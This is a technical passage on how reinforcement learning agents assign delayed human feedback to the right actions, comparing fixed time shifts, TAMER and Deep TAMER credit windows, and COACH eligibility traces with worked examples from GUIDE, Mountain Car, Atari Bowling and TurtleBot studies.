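The agent played three games. In bowling, it chose where to release the ball, when to steer it and in which direction. In the treasure hunt, it explored a maze it could only partly see, in rounds of at most 15 seconds. It picked a point to move to, and a simple planner steered it there. Hide-and-seek used the same controls, but the target was an opponent that ran away when the agent came near.

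GUIDE adds the shifted rating to the game's own reward:

$$r_t = r^{\text{human}}_t + r^{\text{game}}_t.$$

DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then learns from the sum. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the trainer's ratings, and its predictions replace them when the trainer stops. Any error in the shift therefore continues to affect learning after the trainer stops, because the second network learned from the misplaced ratings.

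Guidance lasted 10 minutes, followed by 10 minutes with the predicted ratings. Ji and Chen (2025) reused the data and kept GUIDE's guidance phase in *Pref-GUIDE*, but they report 5 minutes of guidance for bowling. The GUIDE researchers compared their method with DDPG learning from the game's reward alone, and with c-Deep TAMER, their version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions.

All the methods did about equally well in bowling. In the two maze games, agents guided by the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 percent higher than DDPG and 50 percent higher than c-Deep TAMER. They also matched the ordinary learners' final performance in half the training time. With all 50 trainers, GUIDE still clearly beat DDPG, and it led c-Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

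The comparison with DDPG is good evidence that feedback from ordinary people, moved back by a rough constant, can speed up learning. It doesn't show that the shift was necessary, since DDPG received no human feedback. GUIDE with no shift might have done nearly as well, or much worse.

The comparison with c-Deep TAMER is even weaker evidence about the effect of delay, because the two systems differed in so many other ways. In the c-Deep TAMER setup described in *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), trainers clicked a positive or a negative button, and the agent learned from those clicks alone, without the game's reward. GUIDE's agent got a graded rating at every decision, plus a reward for finding the treasure. Either advantage could account for a large gap between the two systems.

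The two learners also react differently to a misplaced signal. c-Deep TAMER picks the action with the best predicted immediate feedback, so a click credited to the wrong action doesn't count toward the right one. GUIDE's learner passes reward back to earlier actions, as the kitchen agent did, but with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.75. A rating that lands two steps late therefore still counts at 98 percent toward the return of the action the trainer meant. However, a rating moved back too far lands before that action and adds nothing to its return. With this kind of learner, a shift that is slightly too short is therefore safer than one that is slightly too long.

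A fair test would hold the interface, the rewards and the learning algorithm constant and change only the shift. Researchers could run part of this test offline by training the rating predictor on GUIDE's recorded ratings several times, with a different shift each time. A full test needs new training runs, because the agent's behavior depends on the feedback it has already received.

Zhang and colleagues argue that continuous rating makes a constant delay a reasonable assumption. This is partly plausible, since a trainer who is already following the action with a cursor doesn't have to decide each time whether to respond. But emotion raters also follow a recording with a cursor, and their delays vary widely. When Khorram and colleagues had a network learn a single delay from the data, the delay was usually between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. Networks that could use different delays for different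 kinds of sound predicted the ratings better, and needed at least 8 delays on the calm-to-excited scale and 16 on the negative-to-positive scale for the best results. Passages with laughter needed shorter delays than other passages. Some of the improvement may have come from using a more flexible network, but the laughter result is hard to explain with a constant delay.

GUIDE's time steps are so short that small variations in a trainer's delay can match feedback to the wrong step. Ji and Chen equate ten consecutive ratings with 5 seconds, or half a second each. If a trainer's delays in the maze games were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the 1-second shift would match feedback to the right step half the time. If the trainer always took 1.5 seconds, the match would always be one step off. GUIDE worked anyway, which suggests that small errors did limited harm in these games, perhaps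 because consecutive moves often went in the same direction and the learner passed credit back to earlier steps.

### When a fixed shift is enough

If delays and judged moments are evenly spread, a constant shift assigns feedback to the right action at least 90 percent of the time when the range of delays is no wider than 40 percent of the duration of the step, or of the run of identical actions. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds therefore requires actions lasting at least 1.5 seconds, which Nexi's actions just meet. With the 0.2-to-4-second range assumed for Deep TAMER, each action would have to last at least 9.5 seconds.

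The exact value of the constant matters much less. With one-second steps and delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, a shift that is wrong by 0.1 seconds lowers the hit rate from 90 to 87.5 percent. A short calibration is enough for that accuracy. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022) describes a study in which people marked laughter in recordings. The researchers mixed in six clips with known start and end times and used each person's average delay as the shift. With delays as regular as those in the example, an average over six clips would typically be off by about 0.05 seconds, which lowers the hit rate by less than one percentage point.

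Emotion research gives some support for using only a fixed delay, which often did about as well as the more elaborate correction that Mariooryad and Busso proposed. But the delay has to suit what people are rating. Khorram and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the best shift was 4 seconds for ratings of how excited a speaker was and 2 seconds for ratings of how positive the speaker was.

A fixed shift is a sensible choice for an agent that acts slowly or repeats the same action for a second or two, especially if its trainer's reaction time is consistent. It is a poor choice for an agent that changes its action several times a second, because the learner would give full credit to a single step, probably the wrong one. If the agent quickly corrected a mistake, the learner would often penalize the correction instead of the mistake.

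## Spreading one signal over several recent actions

A fixed shift gives the whole signal to one action, even when three or four actions are about equally likely to be the target. The learner can instead estimate the probability that each action is the target and count the signal toward each in proportion. Knox and Stone built this into TAMER in 2009. Deep TAMER calculated these probabilities the same way but used them differently, which changes what the agent learns.

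### Credit as a slice of the delay distribution

Let $f$ be the probability density of the feedback delay. When signal $j$ arrives at time $t^f_j$, step $i$ began $t^f_j - t^s_i$ seconds ago and ended $t^f_j - t^e_i$ seconds ago. The judged event fell within that step if the delay lies between those two ages. The step's credit is therefore

$$c_{ij} = \int_{t^f_j - t^e_i}^{t^f_j - t^s_i} f(x)\,dx.$$

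On a graph of the density, this is the area of a vertical slice as wide as the time step.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone spread the delays evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so the density is 2.5 per second in that range and zero elsewhere. Suppose a signal arrives just as a 0.15-second step ends.

| Step, newest first | Age when the signal arrives | Overlap with 0.2 to 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
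| 1 | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

If the trainer had pressed the button 0.1 seconds earlier, steps 1 and 2 would get no credit, steps 3 and 4 would still get 0.375 each, and a fifth, older step would get 0.25. The published TAMER algorithm, which checks for feedback only once per step, treats both presses alike.

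The credits for a signal should add up to 1, but near the start of a run they may not. If the signal arrives 0.3 seconds after the agent's first action, the agent has taken only two steps, and their credits are 0 and 0.25. The learner should divide each credit by the total, which gives the first action full credit. This assumes the signal isn't a late response to the previous run.

### The 2009 algorithm line by line

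TAMER's feedback model for Mountain Car is linear. It describes each state and action by a list of numbers, the features $\phi$, and predicts the feedback as $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $w$ is a list of adjustable weights. Knox and Stone's algorithm with credit assignment runs as follows:

- **Lines 1 to 4** create an empty window of past steps and set the state, features and weights to zero.
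- **Line 5** starts a loop that runs once per time step.
- **Lines 6 and 7** read the clock and collect any feedback since the previous step.
- **Line 8** skips the update if there was no feedback, since silence is ambiguous.
- **Lines 9 to 13** go through the window, multiply each past step's features by its credit, and add up the results to get $\Phi = \sum_i c_i \phi_i$.
- **Line 14** subtracts the prediction from the signal to get the error, $e = h - w \cdot \Phi$.
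- **Line 15** changes the weights by $\alpha e \Phi$, where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far one signal can move them.
- **Lines 17 to 20** observe the new state, predict the feedback for each available action, and carry out the action with the highest prediction.
- **Line 21** adds that action's features to the window and removes steps too old to receive credit.
- **Line 22** waits for the next time step.

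Lines 16 and 23 only close the update and the loop.

Suppose the signal from the table has a value of −1, the step size is 0.1, all weights start at zero, and each action has a feature that no other action shares. The model predicts 0, so the error is −1. The update changes the predictions for steps 2, 3 and 4 by −0.025, −0.0375 and −0.0375, and the prediction for step 1 stays at zero.

### Two losses built from the same credits

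A loss is the quantity a learner tries to make small. Because TAMER's model is linear, $w \cdot \Phi$ equals the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for the separate actions, and the algorithm compares that sum with the signal:

$$\ell_{\text{TAMER}} = \Big(h - \sum_i c_i \hat H_i\Big)^2.$$

Warnell and colleagues instead compare every action's own prediction with the full signal and weight each squared error by the action's credit:

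$$\ell_{\text{Deep}} = \sum_i c_i \big(h - \hat H_i\big)^2.$$

For actions with separate features, and leaving out a factor of 2 that the step size can absorb, the two losses change a prediction by

$$\Delta \hat H_i = \alpha c_i \Big(h - \sum_k c_k \hat H_k\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta \hat H_i = \alpha c_i \big(h - \hat H_i\big).$$

When all predictions are zero, these are identical. They separate as training goes on. If the same signal of −1 keeps arriving after the same actions, TAMER stops changing its predictions once their weighted sum reaches −1. Until then each prediction moves in proportion to its credit, so they settle at

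$$\hat H_i = -\frac{c_i}{0.25^2 + 0.375^2 + 0.375^2} = -\frac{c_i}{0.34375},$$

or about −0.73, −1.09 and −1.09. Deep TAMER's loss keeps moving each prediction until it matches the signal, so all three settle at −1. An action with little credit only takes longer to get there.

Neither answer is obviously right, since one repeated situation can't reveal which of the three actions the trainer disliked. TAMER's loss leaves room for many answers. Predictions of −4, 0 and 0 would fit the signal just as well, and if other signals showed that the two older actions were fine, TAMER could move toward those values. Deep TAMER's loss has only one best answer for this signal. When the credits add up to 1, the two losses are related by

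$$\ell_{\text{Deep}} = \ell_{\text{TAMER}} + \sum_i c_i\big(\hat H_i - \bar H\big)^2, \qquad \bar H = \sum_i c_i \hat H_i.$$

The extra term is the spread of the predictions within the window, so Deep TAMER's loss penalizes the model for predicting different feedback for neighboring actions, even when the trainer would rate them differently.

### What the penalty does to good and bad actions

Let $H_i$ be the feedback the trainer would give to action $i$. If each signal has one target and the credits are the correct probabilities, the average signal following a given set of actions is

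$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \sum_i c_i H_i.$$

This is exactly the form of TAMER's prediction. With enough signals from varied situations, minimizing the squared error can recover the true values. Deep TAMER's loss gives each action a weighted average of all the signals that might have been about it:

$$\hat H_i = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij} h_j}{\sum_j c_{ij}}.$$

Many of those signals were about its neighbors.

Suppose a good action worth +1 and a bad one worth −1 always occur close together. For half of the signals, the correct credits are 0.6 for the good action and 0.4 for the bad one. For the other half they are the reverse. The average signal is +0.2 in one group and −0.2 in the other, so TAMER has two equations:

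$$0.6\,\hat H_{\text{good}} + 0.4\,\hat H_{\text{bad}} = 0.2, \qquad 0.4\,\hat H_{\text{good}} + 0.6\,\hat H_{\text{bad}} = -0.2.$$

Solving the equations gives the true values, +1 and −1. Deep TAMER instead learns $0.6(0.2) + 0.4(-0.2) = +0.04$ for the good action and −0.04 for the bad one.

In general, if an average share $q$ of each signal's credit goes to the right action, Deep TAMER learns a value of $2q - 1$ for the good action. In this example, $q$ is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 0.52. If $q$ is below 0.5, the learned value is negative and the good action looks bad.

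With two candidates and correct credits, $q$ can't fall below 0.5, but with more candidates it easily can. In the Mountain Car example, the right step gets an average credit of $0.25^2 + 0.375^2 + 0.375^2$, or about 0.344. Suppose the agent takes one good action in the middle of a long run of bad ones, and signals are equally likely to be about any of them. Even with a perfect delay distribution, Deep TAMER's loss gives that good action a value of $2(0.344) - 1$, or about −0.31.

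A prediction with the wrong sign need not ruin the policy. The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback, so Knox and Stone require only that the model rank the actions in a given state correctly. At −0.31, the good action ranks below any action the agent has not yet tried, whose prediction is still near zero. If the alternatives turn out to be bad and their predictions fall to −1, the agent will return to the good action. The ranking itself goes wrong when the actions occur in different contexts, because a bad action that usually occurs among good ones can end up at +0.31, above a good action that usually occurs among bad ones.

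### What has to be true for the credits to work

TAMER's advantage depends on varied data. If the credits in the two-action example had always been 0.6 for the good action and 0.4 for the bad one, TAMER would have only one equation for two unknowns. Starting from zero, it would settle at about +0.23 for the good action and +0.15 for the bad one, while Deep TAMER would give both +0.2. Some variety arises naturally, because trainers give feedback at different points in a step and the same action occurs alongside different actions.

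Separating the actions also takes more feedback. In the example with two groups of signals, TAMER's estimate for the good action is three times the average of one group minus twice the average of the other, which magnifies any random error in those averages. If both averages are equally uncertain, the estimate is 3.6 times as uncertain as either.

A wrong delay distribution can hurt TAMER more than Deep TAMER for the same reason. Suppose the learner swaps the 0.6 and 0.4 for every signal, perhaps because it assumes delays one step too short. TAMER then learns −1 for the good action and +1 for the bad one, the reverse of the true values. Deep TAMER also gets the order wrong, but its values are only −0.04 and +0.04. TAMER's loss might therefore do worse than Deep TAMER's when the delay is poorly known and the trainer is noisy, even though it gives the better answer under ideal conditions.

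Both calculations so far assume one target per signal. Warnell and colleagues instead expect a signal to correspond to several recent actions, and if a trainer really is judging the whole window, giving every action in it the full −1 is reasonable. But they also define each action's weight as the probability that the feedback applies to it, using the same integral as TAMER. If the feedback is for the whole window, those probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 1, because every action in the window could have a probability near 1 regardless of how the trainer's reaction time varied.

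The integral also treats every moment of recent behavior as equally likely to draw a response. Real trainers may respond to a collision and ignore most ordinary driving. Let $r_i$ be how readily the trainer responds to action $i$. The correct credit is then

$$\tilde c_i = \frac{r_i c_i}{\sum_k r_k c_k}.$$

In the Mountain Car example, suppose the action with a credit of 0.25 was an obvious mistake, and the trainer is five times as likely to respond to a mistake as to anything else. The mistake's credit should then be $1.25 / (1.25 + 0.75)$, or 0.625. This makes it the most likely of the three candidates to have prompted the feedback, although timing alone would rank it last.

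### Individual and aggregate reward

Poole and Lee call the 2009 calculation "delay-weighted, individual reward", because each signal leads to its own update. Knox's doctoral thesis describes another version, "delay-weighted aggregate reward", which adds up everything credited to an action before the model learns from it. The label for action $i$ is

$$L_i = \sum_j c_{ij} h_j,$$

and the model learns to predict that label.

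A single −1 in the Mountain Car example produces labels of −0.25, −0.375 and −0.375. If the trainer quickly presses the button three times, the labels roughly triple. So the model predicts how much feedback an action receives, which depends on how often the trainer responds as well as what they think of the action. In the Nexi experiment by Knox and colleagues, for example, each press was worth only 1, but the color scales for the learned predictions ran from −5 to 5 for most of the behaviors.

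The aggregate version turns each action into one ordinary training example with one label, so any regression method can learn from it. Nexi's feedback model averaged the labels of similar past situations and had no weights to adjust. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) used the aggregate version in a Mario game, with a model that splits situations into groups and fits a separate linear formula to each.

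Aggregate labels also mix feedback for neighboring actions. If the trainer sends one signal per step, the lone good action among bad ones again gets an average label of about −0.31. The results differ from Deep TAMER's when the trainer responds less often. Deep TAMER divides by the total credit an action has received, so a rarely punished action's label can still reach −1. The aggregate version doesn't divide this way, so the same action gets a label closer to zero.

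Actions that receive no feedback are a problem because a learner that labels them zero treats silence as a neutral rating. Li and colleagues suspend learning until the next signal, and point out that Knox's version did not.

*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of tone of voice as feedback, uses a similar calculation. It cites Knox and Stone for its credit rule and uses a gamma distribution for the delay, but it multiplies the signal by each action's credit before updating the model. If the signal is −1, an action with a credit of 0.25 receives −0.25. This treats uncertainty about which action the trainer was judging as a milder judgment. An action that the trainer hates will seem only slightly bad if it always shares its credit with three others.

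### Removing old actions from the window

If feedback is delayed by at most 0.6 seconds, the learner can drop a step 0.6 seconds after it ends, because no new signal can be about that step. At Mountain Car's speed, this leaves at most five steps in the window.

A delay distribution with a long tail has no natural cutoff, so the designer has to choose when the remaining credit is small enough to ignore. In Knox and Stone's example gamma distribution, only 0.6 percent of delays exceed two seconds, so dropping older actions is harmless if that distribution is accurate. But if the trainer sometimes takes three seconds to respond, the action being judged will already have left the window, and the learner will divide the signal among other actions.

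The aggregate version has to store signals as well as actions. In Poole and Lee's description, the learner discards a signal once it assigns near-zero credit to every remaining action. An action's label isn't final until the longest plausible delay has passed, because another signal about that action may still arrive. With individual updates, the agent can change its behavior as soon as the trainer presses the button.

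Deep TAMER pairs each signal with every action that has nonzero credit for it, and keeps all these pairs. It trains on each new signal when it arrives, and on random samples of the stored pairs every 10 time steps. The trainers gave around 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, and each signal's window contained 76 actions, which makes about 76,000 pairs.

This repetition makes the choice of loss matter more. After one small update from zero, TAMER's loss and Deep TAMER's loss give the same predictions. The more often the learner reuses the same signals, the closer Deep TAMER's predictions come to the blurred averages.

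### Tetris, Mountain Car and Bowling

The best-known TAMER result comes from Tetris, a slow game for which Knox and Stone used a simpler version of the algorithm that gives each signal entirely to the previous action. The result is therefore not evidence about spreading credit. Nine people trained agents, and after two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game of the run that counted. The best comparable method that learned after every move took 120 games to reach about 50 lines per game.

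Knox and Stone did use credit assignment in Mountain Car, with 19 trainers. Each trainer taught three agents for 20 episodes each, and the first agent counted as practice. They compared the TAMER agents with two copies of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the task's own reward. They tuned one copy to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode copy throughout. They beat the 20-episode copy for the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. The five best trainers' agents outperformed both copies, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-episode copy.

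These results show that people can train an agent even at Mountain Car's speed, but not how much the credit calculation helped. Knox and Stone did not run TAMER with timestamp matching or a fixed shift of 0.4 seconds. Either might have worked well, since the agent has to push the car in the same direction for many steps in a row.

Deep TAMER's main test was Atari Bowling, where the agent received only the two most recent screen images. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed their trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same time.

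Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which also failed. But the two methods differed in much more than their losses. Deep TAMER replaced the linear model with a deep network, and added the store of past feedback and a separate network already trained to compress the game's images. Warnell and colleagues think the linear model probably caused TAMER's failure because it could not handle raw images. That seems likely, so we can't tell from this experiment which loss is better.

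The bowling experiment shows that an agent can learn even when each signal is spread over many actions. The trainers gave about one signal every 25 time steps, and the window was 76 steps long, so about three signals applied to each action. The delay distribution was flat, so all three counted equally. Each action's value was therefore roughly the average of the feedback that arrived 0.2 to 4 seconds later. The similarity between frames probably helped, because the agent had little need to tell one step from the next while it moved the bowler into position.

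Poole and Lee varied the credit calculation itself. They report that Deep TAMER performed well with a flat distribution from 0.28 to 4 seconds and far worse with Knox and Stone's example gamma distribution, which would miss many target actions if bowling trainers respond slowly. This is a reason not to use that example as a default, but it gives little evidence about whether a gamma distribution fitted to the actual trainers would beat a flat one.

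A researcher could easily compare the two losses by reusing Deep TAMER's recordings. Its training batches already contain all the actions in each signal's window, so the researcher could add up the weighted predictions and compare the sum with the signal without changing the network or the data. The test would need some moments where the signal's true target is known, because a model can predict later signals well and still credit the wrong action.

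### Using what the signal says as well as when it came

The credits so far depend only on the clock, but the signal's content is also evidence. Suppose a "bad" signal arrives and one of the candidates is an action this trainer has often punished, while the others are actions they usually praise. The often-punished action is the more likely target. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence:

$$P(z_j = i \mid h_j) = \frac{c_{ij}\,P(h_j \mid s_i, a_i)}{\sum_k c_{kj}\,P(h_j \mid s_k, a_k)}.$$

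Here $P(h_j \mid s_i, a_i)$ is the estimated chance that the trainer would respond to that action with that signal. In the Mountain Car example, suppose this chance is 0.9 for the action with a credit of 0.25 and 0.1 for the other two. The first action's credit then rises to $0.225/0.3$, or 0.75. The learner can use the new credits to improve its feedback model, recalculate the credits with the improved model, and repeat. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization.

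A learner that combines timing with its own predictions to assign blame can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a robot makes an error and corrects it, and timing alone puts 70 percent of the blame on the error and 30 percent on the correction. If a few misplaced signals have already led the model to estimate a 0.9 chance that the correction draws a "bad" signal and only a 0.1 chance that the error does, the calculation assigns 79 percent of the blame to the correction. The next update then strengthens the model's wrong estimate. It would be sensible to rely on timing alone until the learner has a fair amount of feedback.

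No one seems to have published a test of this calculation with a live trainer, though some methods use part of the idea. MacGlashan and colleagues' +4 button for judging a whole stretch of behavior is a hand-built example, since the signal's value determined how far back the credit went. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) treats feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits instead of as a number. Li and colleagues report that this method can also learn from a lack of feedback and that it learned faster than methods that treat feedback as a number. A learner could use a trainer's habits, such as always punishing mistakes but seldom praising anything, to estimate $P(h \mid s, a)$.

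Recent systems for live trainers still mostly use timing to assign credit. GUIDE and *Pref-GUIDE* returned to shifting feedback by a fixed amount of time. The *Algorithm Example* tutorial for CREW, a platform used in this kind of research, still presents Deep TAMER's credit window as the way to account for reaction time.

Researchers working on language-model agents have started to use the content of feedback, but this feedback comes from software. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) searches the text that the environment returns after each action. Phrases such as "you open" or "you pick up" count as progress, while messages about invalid or redundant actions count against the step. The method uses these judgments to adjust how much each step contributes to learning. It doesn't have to handle delay, because each message is already matched to the action that caused it.

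Spoken feedback could help a learner in a similar way. If the trainer says "don't turn there" and only one action in the credit window was a turn, the learner can give that action all the credit, even if the timing made it an unlikely target.

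## Using eligibility traces

TAMER keeps a list of recent actions and works out each one's credit when a signal arrives. A learner can instead keep a single running record, called an *eligibility trace*, which fades with time. It then applies each signal to every action in the record at once, giving the newest actions the most credit.

Let $g_t$ be the adjustment to the policy that would make the action at step $t$ more likely. At every step the learner updates the trace $e$ by

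$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + g_t,$$

where the decay $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. An action from $k$ steps ago therefore has a weight of $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the newest action counts in full, the one before it counts half and the next a quarter. With $\lambda = 0$, only the newest action counts.

Reinforcement learning has used eligibility traces since at least 1983, mainly to pass reward back to the actions that led to it. People may learn in a similar way. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017), models with a trace were better than models without one at explaining how people learned long sequences from delayed feedback.

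### The COACH update

MacGlashan and colleagues used traces in COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH has no feedback model and changes the policy directly. It treats each signal as an estimate of the action's *advantage*,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is its expected return if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. The advantage is positive when an action is better than what the agent usually does. This is consistent with how the trainers of the virtual dog gave feedback, since they graded improvement as well as quality.

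The version for fast agents, Real-time COACH, does the following at each time step:

1. The agent picks an action according to its policy and carries it out.
2. The software adds up any feedback since the last step to get $f$.
3. It looks up the state and action from $d$ steps ago, where $d$ is a fixed shift for the trainer's reaction time.
4. It fades the trace and adds that older action: $e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d}) / \pi(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})$.
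5. It changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by $\alpha f e$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The fraction in step 4 is the adjustment $g$ for the older action. Praise moves the policy toward the actions in the trace, and blame moves it away from them. If $f$ is zero, the trace still fades and adds another action, but the policy doesn't change.

Suppose a robot acts every 33 milliseconds. It turns left by mistake for one second, then corrects itself by turning right. A "bad" signal arrives 0.2 seconds after the correction begins, and $\lambda$ is 0.95. Without a shift, the trace holds six right turns with a total weight of 5.3 and thirty left turns with a total weight of 11.5, so the left turns get 69 percent of the blame. Shifting the trace back six steps removes the right turns, so the left turns get all the blame.

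A slower trainer might press the button 0.5 seconds after the correction begins. Even with the shift, the trace then holds nine right turns, and the mistake's share of the blame falls to 57 percent. If the trainer presses it more than about 0.57 seconds after the correction begins, the correction gets more blame than the mistake.

### What the decay settings mean

A trace's half-life is the number of steps after which an action's weight has halved:

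$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda}.$$

For the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a trace with $\lambda = 0.95$ for the +1 and −1 buttons, which has a half-life of 13.5 steps, or 0.45 seconds. The +4 button used a separate trace with $\lambda = 0.9999$, which has a half-life of about 6,900 steps, or 229 seconds. The training sessions lasted less than two minutes, so this trace decayed by less than a third during a session.

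The table compares these weights with an even spread from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and with a gamma curve like the one in the calibration example, which started at 0.30 seconds and had a mean of 0.90. Each row gives the share of a signal's credit that goes to actions of different ages, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Weighting | Under 0.2 s | 0.2 to 0.8 s | 0.8 to 2 s | Over 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
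| $\lambda = 0.95$, no shift | 27% | 44% | 24% | 4% |
| $\lambda = 0.95$, six-step shift | 0% | 61% | 33% | 6% |
| $\lambda = 0.9999$, six-step shift, after two minutes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Even spread | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gamma curve | 0% | 46% | 53% | 1% |

Without a shift, a quarter of the credit goes to actions too recent for the trainer to have judged. The shift fixes that, but the weights still have the wrong shape. They peak at 0.2 seconds, about as fast as anyone can respond, and fall from there, whereas the gamma curve peaks at 0.7 seconds.

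MacGlashan and colleagues let the trainer choose between a short and a long eligibility trace with each button press, because a trainer won't always want to reward a long history of actions. The short trace allows for uncertainty about reaction time, and the long one is for praising a whole stretch of behavior.

The setting for the long trace was extreme. Two minutes into a session, the robot's first action would still have 70 percent of its original weight. By then, the long trace's weights would add up to about 3,050, compared with 20 for the short one, so a +4 would have roughly 600 times the total effect of a +1. If the trainer meant to praise the last ten seconds, about 90 percent of the credit would go to earlier actions. A half-life of ten seconds, which seems closer to what such a trainer wants, would need a $\lambda$ of about 0.9977.

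How quickly a trace fades depends on both the decay value and the length of the time step. On Nexi, with steps of 1.5 seconds, a trace with $\lambda = 0.95$ would have a half-life of about 20 seconds. A half-life of $H$ seconds with steps of $T$ seconds requires $\lambda = 2^{-T/H}$.

### The TurtleBot study

MacGlashan and colleagues trained the TurtleBot to do five things with a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The robot could move forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. It detected the objects using a camera and image features that the researchers had designed by hand. The trainer, who was one of the researchers, gave feedback with a game controller.

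Three of the behaviors needed only direct feedback. In push–pull, the robot approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near. In hide, it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a far one. In ball following, it drove to the ball.

The other two behaviors built on earlier training. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was near, then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For cylinder navigation, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder, and pressed +4. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball.

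COACH learned all five behaviors, each in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. With TAMER, the trainer successfully taught only the three simpler ones. TAMER used the same image features as COACH and the aggregate version of its credit calculation, with credit spread evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the feedback.

TAMER failed at cylinder navigation because it lacked an eligibility trace, or at least because its credit didn't go back far enough in time. By the time the robot had followed the ball to the cylinder, most of the actions worth rewarding were too old to receive any credit. A second, much longer credit window for the +4 button might have solved this without a trace. The long trace also gave most of its credit to actions from before the final approach, but this may have done little harm because many of those actions were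 correct ball following.

TAMER's failure at "alternate" had a different cause. After learning about the cylinder, the robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this to how TAMER interprets feedback. To demonstrate the problem in a separate test, they taught TAMER to stay still in front of the ball by giving many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward.

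This happens because TAMER is trained to predict the amount of feedback. Suppose it predicts +8 for staying and +5 for moving forward. A +1 for staying is less than predicted, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, and once that falls below +5, the robot moves forward. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

A simulation by the same researchers separates the two explanations better than the robot study does. In a small grid world, COACH and TAMER both assigned each signal to the last action, with no delay and no trace. TAMER did slightly better when feedback rated each action by whether it was correct. When feedback gave the action's advantage, COACH did best, and 29 percent of TAMER's runs failed to reach the goal in any of their 100 attempts. The difference in results must come from how the methods use feedback. But the simulated TAMER added up the feedback for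 each action instead of predicting its size, so it can't have failed in quite the same way as the robot did.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested the trace in the simulation. When the only feedback was a reward at the goal and penalties for bad squares, COACH performed poorly with $\lambda = 0$ but learned reasonable behavior with $\lambda = 0.9$. This supports using traces when actions have distant consequences. MacGlashan and colleagues take it as support for using them with delayed feedback, but every signal in the simulation arrived on time.

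The robot study used one expert trainer, didn't measure success rates, and didn't test COACH without the trace or the shift. It therefore shows that the whole method can work at 30 decisions a second, but not how much the trace contributed.

### Deep COACH

COACH used each moment of training once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep COACH, which replaces the single trace with a store of short windows so that it can learn from raw images with little feedback. Each window ends when the trainer gives a signal and holds up to ten actions taken since the previous signal. During training, the learner repeatedly draws 16 windows at random, computes a new trace for each and multiplies it by the signal that ended the window.

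The policy has usually changed since the trainer gave the feedback, so the learner multiplies each action's contribution by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}.$$

An action that had a probability of 0.8 at the time and now has a probability of 0.2 counts for a quarter as much. This corrects for how often the agent takes the action, but it doesn't update the trainer's judgment. If trainers praise improvement, stored praise for a mediocre action keeps pushing the policy back toward that action even after the agent has learned a better one.

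Deep COACH used $\lambda = 0.35$ and a shift of one step. In a full ten-step window, the newest action gets 65 percent of the credit, the next 23 percent and the third 8 percent. The newest four together get over 98 percent, so the limit on the window's length hardly matters. Arumugam and colleagues warn that a window may contain behavior the trainer didn't mean to judge, but with this decay only the last few actions could receive much misplaced credit. It is unclear how long those actions lasted, because the paper gives the length of one step as just over a second but also describes slowing the game to four actions a second.

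Two of the paper's authors trained agents in the video game Minecraft, in a room with a gold block at its center. The agent could move forward or turn either way. One task was to reach the block, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals.

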